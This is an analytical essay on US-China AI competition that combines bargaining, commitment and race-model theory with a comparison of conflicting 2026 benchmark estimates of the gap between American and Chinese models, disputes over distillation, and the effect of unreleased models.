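AI may produce unusually fast shifts in power because it helps researchers build better AI. If the leader's systems let it progress twice as fast as its rival, a six-month lead grows to 18 months in a year, measured in months of the rival's progress. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on hardware that would let AI chips prove how their owners had used them, Aarne and Petrie warn that laggards might find it practically impossible to catch up while such growth continued. They think this gives states a reason to take destabilizing steps early, either to stop a rival or to start such growth first.

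Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that a leading state might make. It could promise to preserve the balance of power, for example by capping its computing power or sharing its best models. Or it could promise only that its AI would not threaten other countries' security, while keeping its economic and technological advantages. Leaders would much prefer the second promise. Aarne and Petrie expect that laggards may instead use their military and economic leverage early, while they still have it, to push for a preserved balance. Two governments could agree to the month on the size of the present lead and still deadlock over which promise the leader should make.

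Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply Powell's argument to the United States and consider whether the country could persuade its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They claim only that rivals might fear this enough to consider a preventive attack, not that AI will make such a threat possible. A country's current behavior is poor evidence of what it would do with far more power, and its leaders and their aims may change before then.

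The usual ways of making a promise credible work badly here. Public promises rely on voters or other countries to punish a government that breaks its word, but voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them, and a dominant state might not care what other countries did. A government could spend heavily now to show its good faith, but Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state would spend as readily as a peaceful one, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is dominant. They are more hopeful about a deposit of assets that a state would forfeit if it broke its word and recover if it kept it. In the three-period example, the leader gains 1.0 by abandoning the even split in the second period, so it would have to deposit more than 1.0, a whole period's prize, in advance. If the gains from dominance were enormous, a large enough deposit might be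 impossible.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), concludes that no realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. But it also argues that if superintelligence brings a non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or internal political disruption, both the United States and China would prefer not to build it. A state that believed this would gain little by breaking a promise not to build it, so the promise would need much less enforcement. The argument is useful only if both governments come to share that belief.

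The leading state also has a commitment problem. If it pauses so that its rival can catch up, its position weakens. If the pause lasts too long, the rival would move ahead, and the former leader would have to rely on it to keep any limits they had agreed on. Both sides may therefore refuse the same pause, even if they agree on how many months apart they are.

The theory's most extreme prediction, preventive war, may be unlikely in this case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other's data centers would be extremely dangerous. But these reasons to doubt that the laggard would start a war do little to make a deal more likely, because the laggard can still refuse limits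 and build as fast as it can.

### When the speed of the shift is itself disputed

Nobody knows how fast a lead in AI will grow. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength, while earlier theory had stressed economic growth that no one chose. They find that peace holds when rivals can see such investment, because the threat of preventive war deters it. When a state can invest undetected, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a fait accompli. Knowing this, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

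An AI company's decision to put an unreleased model to work on its own research is hard to see from outside, so AI seems closer to the undetected case. In an adapted version of the three-period example, the laggard doesn't know whether the leader is about to pull away. If the leader isn't, the laggard's chance in a contest stays at one half, an even split lasts, and the laggard gets 1.5 by accepting it. If the leader is, accepting the split gets the laggard only 0.5. A contest would get it 1.3, so accepting is better on average only if the laggard thinks the chance of a breakaway is below 20 percent. A leader that isn't about to pull away could offer the laggard up to 0.7 of the prize in the first period before it would prefer a contest, which would raise the threshold to 40 percent.

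On these numbers, better information can make a deal possible. An inspection that lowered the laggard's estimate of the chance of a breakaway from 50 percent to 10 percent would make it willing to sign, even though the leader's promises were no more binding than before. But if an inspection raised the estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent, the laggard would reject a deal it would otherwise have accepted.

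Patell and Guest argue that the United States has less to do to reassure its rivals if they doubt that AI can bring domination at all, that the United States is on course to achieve it, or that it would abuse its position if it did. The same is true if rivals expect any advantage to be temporary. A precise and alarming measurement could therefore make reassurance harder.

Under the commitment argument, measurement is still useful, but the number of months between the two countries' best public models matters less than how quickly each is improving and whether an unseen jump is coming.

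### Why rivals who know the gap may take more risks

The other argument concerns what happens during a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

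Every team receives 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner receives 1 and each other team receives 1 minus its enmity, e. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster for a team with e = 1, while a team with e = 0 does not care who wins. Skill matters more when μ is large, since a team can never gain more than 1 point by giving up safety.

The authors compared three conditions. With two teams, their formulas give these choices:

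- No information: neither team knows even its own capability. Both choose a safety level of μ/2e.
- Private information: each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. It chooses x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk.
- Public information: both teams know both capabilities. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it chose a higher level, the laggard would find it worthwhile to cut more corners and overtake it.

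In each condition, a result above 1 means full safety. The chance of disaster depends on how much skill matters and how hostile the teams are.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

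The table averages over many possible pairs of teams, but one example shows why knowledge can help or harm. Suppose μ is 2, enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 1.5. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.3, it chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, it chooses full safety, and the chance falls to zero. In this example, disclosure makes the race safer when the rival is less than half as capable as the leader and more dangerous when it is more than half as capable.

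When skill matters a great deal, most of the average risk comes from pairs of teams with similar skill. If each team knows only its own skill, the winner is dangerous only when it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. If the teams also know each other's skill, they only need to be close for the winner to be dangerous, which is more likely. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams should share more information when skill matters little and enmity is low, and keep more secret otherwise. They concede that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

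The safest condition, in which no team knows its own capability, is probably out of reach. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI research at the time as close to that condition, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that regularly train frontier models now know much more about what they can build with their money and chips. The realistic choice for the United States and China is between each knowing only its own capability and both knowing each other's.

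### When disclosure makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, after subtracting what each state gives up for safety, and on a number, m, that they call decisiveness. The formula is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)). A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20.

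They find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners on safety adds little to the chance of winning, so even rivals who know they are close can afford to be careful. But knowing they are close gives both a strong reason to cut corners if a tiny lead decides the race.

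Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that governments confident that rapid progress is near will think it is high. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer of success. Spending rose sharply and scientific openness ended.

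If a lead in AI compounds, a small advantage today would become a large one later, making the race highly decisive. Rivals would then find it hardest to commit to a deal, and revealing that the gap is small would be most dangerous. If progress is gradual and luck matters, both worries weaken and disclosure looks much better.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases that differ in the size of the gap and whether the rivals could see it. Two of them suggest that it is dangerous to hide a large gap or reveal a small one. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the Soviet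 Union revealed a real but small lead when it launched the first satellite in 1957. The American program sped up and, after a failed test in December, launched its first satellite in January 1958.

Two other cases support the same conclusion. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs without setting off a race with its rivals. Most countries that can see how far they trail the nuclear powers have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

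These cases illustrate each combination of gap and openness, but they fit the model loosely. The model predicts how much safety a state gives up, while the missile and satellite cases mostly show how fast states built. In the missile case, a bluff also misled American analysts, and accurate figures would probably have calmed the Americans. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. On this evidence, a government that overestimates a rival that is far behind has good reason to want better estimates.

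In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 participants who played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half steps with a growing risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. But this was an exploratory result, found after the planned predictions had failed, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the researchers included. The opponent's previous choice was a more reliable predictor, as people tended to take risks after their opponent had. The researchers did not vary what players knew about the gap, and each setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The results are therefore weak evidence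 about disclosure between governments, though they cast some doubt on the idea that a laggard will calmly give up once it knows its position.

None of the race models above includes a deal, which changes what they imply for negotiators. In the two-team model with an enmity of 0.5 and a public lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. A binding agreement on full safety that left the leader in front would give them 1 and 0.5. Publishing a small gap makes the race more dangerous, so an agreement becomes more valuable to both sides. But if the governments publish their positions first and then fail to agree, they would return to the race with knowledge that makes it more dangerous.

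Some deals depend on the size of the gap. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact that needs no outside enforcement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of being ahead are high, this pact prevents a race only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. The two governments would need at least a rough estimate of the gap to know whether the pact could last.

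### The veil of uncertainty

There is also an older argument in political economy that ignorance can help people agree. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people agree more easily on general and lasting rules when they cannot predict how those rules will affect them personally, a condition they called the veil of uncertainty. Card players, for example, can settle the rules more easily before the cards are dealt than after they have seen their hands. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international bargaining in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), arguing that states unsure of their future positions have reason to look for arrangements that everyone can regard as fair.

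Two governments that do not know which of them will lead in AI in ten years might both want rules that treat leader and laggard alike. Suppose one rule gives the eventual leader 0.8 of the benefits and the laggard 0.2, and another gives each 0.5. A government with an even chance of leading expects 0.5 from either rule, so it will prefer the equal one if it dislikes risk at all. A government that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of leading expects 0.74 from the unequal rule and will probably hold out for it. An exact measurement of the lead could give a government that confidence and so end its support for the equal rule.

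The argument that uncertainty about who will win makes agreement easier fits the present race poorly if one side believes it is ahead and will stay there. American officials have said publicly that their country leads, and a compounding lead would make the future winner easier to predict. Disputed estimates don't necessarily restore that uncertainty, because each side may be confident in its own estimate. If each government expects to lead, both might even sign a rule that rewards "the leader" without naming it. They would then disagree about which country that was as soon as the rule took effect.

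The two governments are more likely to share doubt about accidents. Neither can predict whose company will lose control of a model first, so each has reason to accept the same duty to warn the other. A government that is sure of its position next year may also be much less sure about 2036. A limit that begins in ten years, or applies to any country whose systems reach a given level of danger, should therefore be easier to accept than one based on today's gap between the two countries.

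### How to tell the explanations apart

The 2026 talks provide little evidence for any of these views, because neither government has proposed a limit for the other to reject. If they start negotiating limits, their counterproposals will provide better evidence. A government that mainly distrusts the other's figures would probably ask to count chips or test models, and soften its terms once it has the results. One that mainly fears the other will break its promises could accept the figures and still ask for a veto over new training runs, shared access to the best models or large concessions at the start.

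The order of events would also help show which problem is blocking a deal. If it is private information, the two sides' positions should move closer as evidence accumulates. If it is commitment, the laggard may harden its position as it becomes surer that the leader is pulling away, much as Britain did once it was surer of Hitler's aims. The laggard should also be keenest to act before power shifts, whether by pressing for a deal or by racing. A delay that suits both sides would be hard to explain if either expected a sudden change in power.

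An unexpected release that shows the gap is small would test the race models. If they are right, companies on both sides should shorten their safety testing or release systems earlier, and governments should become more reluctant to regulate. A release that shows the gap is large should have the opposite effect. Analysts would have to separate these effects from ordinary commercial pressure, because American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones. They could compare periods when officials thought a small lead would be decisive with periods when they did not, since the same news should alarm officials much more when they think a small lead matters that much.

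## How far test-based estimates of the gap disagree

Race models treat the gap between rivals as one number, which each side either knows or does not know, but analysts of the real race have many estimates. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described the lead as gone. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind, according to a Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Both estimates concern the public gap, the lead measured only on models that outsiders can use or test, so secrecy about unreleased models cannot explain why they differ.

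### Three readings of one Chinese model

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. According to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model beat every earlier open model on reasoning tests and matched the best closed models on many of them, but trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on general knowledge.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated V4 the same month. It judged that DeepSeek's figures would make V4 about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

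DeepSeek's own estimate lay between the two. Its report says that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months." The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes this figure and calls it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. *DeepSeek V4*, in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, says the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted. If the United States had offered that May to pause until China caught up, the pause would have lasted two months by one estimate and eight by another.

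CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to check for mistakes. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely to explain the low result.

### How CAISI turns answers into a score

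CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of success. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal exp(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

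CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10 to the power 460/400). Given CAISI's margin of error of 28 points on each score, the ratio is roughly between 11 and 18. The size of the resulting gap in test results depends on how hard the tasks are.

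| GPT-5.5's chance on a task | V4's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 50% | 7% | 43 points |
| 90% | 39% | 51 points |
| 99% | 88% | 11 points |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1 point |

These are predictions for single tasks. A benchmark mixes easy and hard ones, which shrinks the difference between two averages.

The method also relies on one number to describe each model. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and one of its two science tests, but its overall score was 199 points lower because it did much worse at hacking, programming and abstract puzzles. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight. An evaluator who cared only about mathematics would have put V4 ahead of Opus 4.6, a leading American model that was then two months old. Opus 4.6 was itself 261 points behind GPT-5.5, another American model.

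### Easy tests, private tests and test conditions

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and V4 scored 90 percent. Both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish the models. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 scored 44 percent. PortBench is held out, meaning CAISI keeps its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. The other held-out test was the ARC Prize Foundation's set of abstract puzzles, which a few outside organizations may have seen.

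Simple averages of CAISI's published scores show how much the choice of tests matters.

| Tests averaged | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics tests | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| All nine tests | 87% | 72% | 14 points |
| Two held-out tests | 79% | 45% | 34 points |

One explanation for the difference is contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions or close copies of them during training. CAISI's two software tests fit this account. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real bugs to fix, V4 was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5, against 34 on PortBench. But the tests also differ in difficulty and in the skills they require. V4 trailed by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public, so the large gaps are not confined to private tests. (CAISI estimated V4's score there from a subset of the challenges.)

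The same dispute followed GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall, and about level with the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

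Test conditions also affect scores. CAISI limits how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may use on a task, so a wordy model reaches the limit sooner. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI attributes this to differences in token limits, instructions and the software that lets a model run commands. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. That difference is larger than several published estimates of the whole gap between the two countries.

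### What other testers measure

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In its data, which run to December 2025, a small error in a score becomes a large error in months. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145, with a margin of error from about 143 to 147. That range overlaps with the ranges for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, OpenAI's o3 from April and xAI's Grok 4 from July. Kimi was therefore between four and seven months behind, depending on which of them it matched.

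The choice of date for a model can add an equal amount of disagreement. Epoch AI's table lists December 2024 as o3's publication date and April 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. A Chinese model that matched o3 would be four months further behind if the gap were measured from December instead of April.

Stanford University's AI Index reported a much smaller gap. As of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer (described in Rogelberg (2026), *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*). Arena's points follow the same chess convention as CAISI's, so a 39-point lead means winning about 56 percent of votes. The percentage gap means little because the scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 points from every Arena score would leave all the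 predictions the same but raise the gap to about 9 percent. Arena also measures which answers people prefer, and many users would not notice if one model were better at a ten-hour programming job.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite a comparison of countries, although the leading open models this year have been Chinese. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The result depended on the length of the task. According to Clark in *Import AI 465*, GLM-5.2 performed most like a 4.3-month-old model on 70 narrow tests, but most like one nearly seven months old on a long simulated attack.

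*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study by the AI safety mentoring program SPAR, directly compared ways of estimating the gap from test scores. Using data on 447 models up to March 2026, it found a gap of between 1.4 and 6.8 percent depending on which of three metrics was used, a nearly fivefold difference. Developers' own scores were on average 5 points higher than independent scores for the same model and test. This exaggeration did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies, which undercuts the idea that only Chinese figures need discounting. However, with only 194 pairs of scores to compare, the study could have missed a modest difference.

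### Kimi K3 and the figures since July

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. On Arena, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces. Axios used this result as part of its evidence for the claim that the American lead had gone. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 within three points of Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model would perform in real work.

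A week later the American and British institutes published a joint test of its hacking skills, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

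The institutes called these results preliminary. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. They also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows more capability than an ordinary customer could get from those models. The same agency can also get different scores on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this test and 21 percent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier.

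The gap on Artificial Analysis's index then widened and narrowed within weeks. Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April. By October the gap had reached 12 points, after two months in which American companies released several flagship models and Chinese companies released none. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 3. It scored 55. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and three other American flagships tied at 53.

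On December 4, however, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave the same model a score of 46 to 47 and a gap of 11 to 12 points. Newer American models could have widened the gap but could not have lowered Kimi's score. Artificial Analysis may have revised its index, as it does when leading models master the component tests. EconoTimes may also have used an older model's score, since a 12-point gap to Opus 5.5 would have put the best open-weight model before Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

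| Date (2026) | Comparison | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| March | Arena votes | 2.7 percent |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| July | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July | Open against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Kimi K3, average of several tests | 3 points |
| July | Kimi K3, ExploitBench | 44 points |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, average of several tests | 3 points |
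| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, average of several tests | 11 to 12 points |

### Why nobody knows the current gap in months

Nobody can measure how long China takes to match an American model until it has done so, and it has not yet matched the newest ones. CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind, which was the age of an American model with V4's ability. It could not measure how long China would take to match GPT-5.5, and the two periods will differ if either country speeds up or slows down.

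The December report on Kimi K3.1 Pro gives both kinds of figure. It says that the model took 93 days to match an unnamed American closed model, but a model can match an older rival quickly and still be well behind the newest one. The report also says that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5, so a developer's nationality can't explain all of the distance between open and closed models.

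Forecasting the gap means guessing a date that isn't yet known. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### The distillation dispute

Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of exchanges with them. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had used Fable's best answers to improve Kimi K3. According to 佘, Moonshot replied that the gains came mainly from its own new architecture and not from copying existing models.

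The Decoder points out that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. But the scores would also fit if hacking is harder or if Moonshot didn't train for it. A low hacking score can also be deliberate. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot said in October it had deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights. The release dates also limit how much Moonshot could have gained from copying Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July, which left a few weeks at most, though Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

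佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the distillation accusation, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defenses. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so it would have inherited anything that K3 gained from distillation. Moonshot's list of original methods does not rule out distillation either, since a company can invent a new architecture and also train it on a rival's answers.

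Distillation matters for forecasts of the gap but not for rules about present capability, because a model is equally useful and equally dangerous however its developer trained it. If Chinese companies reach the frontier by distilling American models, a three-month gap mostly measures how fast they can copy, and it would grow if American companies stopped releasing their best models or blocked the copying. If Chinese companies reached it by their own methods, they could keep advancing after a cutoff and might overtake the American companies. An American official who believes the first account will treat a small gap as a larger lead than it appears, and a Chinese official who believes the second will treat it as near parity, even if the two agree on every test score.

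### Who publishes the estimates

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls on chip exports. Its duties include evaluating Chinese models and assessing international competition, and NIST, its parent agency, calls it a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI." After the joint test of Kimi K3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI." The department has reasons to favor either a large or a small estimate of the gap, since a large gap suggests that its export controls are working and a small one helps to justify tighter controls.

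Officials and experts in both countries have given figures without a published method. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put it at two to three months in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. The article opened with a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to a record low of 3 percent. Bloomberg's analysts had put it at 6 percent in June and at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

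In these two estimates, each country's expert rates his own side higher, which makes a deal harder. But opinions on the gap don't divide neatly by country. Axios and Stanford, both American, described the lead as nearly gone. DeepSeek conceded a larger gap than CAISI thought DeepSeek's data showed. That admission deserves some weight because it runs against the company's interest, unless DeepSeek hopes that seeming further behind will make it less of a target for export controls. China Daily also quoted Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy, on Chinese models' weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

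Companies have a more direct stake in these estimates. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July. It was also planning to raise more money in Shanghai, so it stood to gain from a claim to match Claude. Chip makers such as Nvidia gain if officials conclude that export controls do little to slow China, so they have a reason to call the gap small. American developers can gain from either account, because a narrow lead supports calls for restrictions on Chinese competitors and a wide one reassures customers. Artificial Analysis is independent of both governments, but it has private investors, including the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who disclosed in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that he had invested in it.

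### Whether CAISI's tests are fair

The strictest estimates come from one of the competing states, and some of the evidence is private. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News called CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation "a hit piece" and argued that tests like PortBench favor American models because open-weight developers cannot prepare for them. The Decoder said in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap while CAISI's showed a widening one.

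CAISI answers that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well, but CAISI could still have chosen, before testing any model, a set that favors American ones. The complaint that developers cannot prepare is weaker, since preparing for a test makes its score unreliable, and American developers should not have seen the questions either. CAISI has not published PortBench, however, so outsiders cannot confirm that American developers had no access to the questions.

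Other testers support part of CAISI's result. UK AISI, which works closely with CAISI but ran its own hacking tests, placed V4 between models that were five and eight months old. The private ARC puzzles, which CAISI did not write, showed a gap of 33 points between V4 and GPT-5.5. CAISI has also since reported smaller gaps, including the four months for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity, which an agency determined to show a large lead would have had reason to avoid. The evidence that V4 was well behind GPT-5.5 in April is strong, but the figure of eight months depends on weighting five fields equally.

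### What would settle the dispute

Testers could measure contamination by writing new tasks after the models' release, of the same kind and difficulty as those in a public benchmark, and comparing each model's scores on the old and new sets. A model that did well only because it had seen the old tasks would score much lower on the new ones. If V4's score dropped no further than GPT-5.5's, contamination would not explain its gap on PortBench. Running each model at several token limits would show how much of a gap comes from the limits.

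CAISI could also publish PortBench after replacing it with a new test, so that DeepSeek and others could rerun the tasks. Chinese officials might still doubt a test written in Washington. Including questions from both countries would answer that objection, but the two governments would have to cooperate on testing.

Some of the claims can also be checked over time. If Chinese models stay eight months behind on CAISI's scale, one should reach GPT-5.5's score of 1260 around the end of December 2026. If the gap is two months, one should have reached it by the end of June. GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, was still at GPT-5.2's level by CAISI's measure. A full CAISI assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro in all five fields would be more informative, and Moonshot published the weights needed for one on November 4.

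The distillation dispute is harder to resolve because the evidence is in private records. American companies have logs of who used their models, and Moonshot knows what it trained on. Neither side has much reason to open those records to the other.

Testing cannot determine how much weight mathematics should get relative to hacking. If an agreement relied on a single overall gap, the two governments would first have to agree on those weights, and each would know which weights favored its own models.

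## What unreleased models hide

The estimates drawn from test scores cover only models that outsiders can use. American developers now keep some of their strongest models off the market, and Chinese developers may do the same. Two governments could therefore agree on every published score and still disagree about the lead.

### How delays change the lead

Take one level of performance, such as solving half the tasks on a hard programming test. Suppose the leader first has a model that good in January and releases it in May, while the follower has one in November and releases it in December. Outsiders see a public gap of seven months, from May to December, but the true lead is ten months, from January to November. The difference comes from how long each side held its model back:

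true lead = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Here the leader's delay is four months and the follower's is one, so the true lead is 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 months. If the follower had reached the same level in June and kept its model private for six months, the true lead would be 7 + 4 − 6 = 5 months.

| Public gap (months) | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
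| 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 9 | −1 |

The public gap is accurate if both sides wait equally long before releasing their models. In the last row, the follower is a month ahead, although its public models appear seven months behind.

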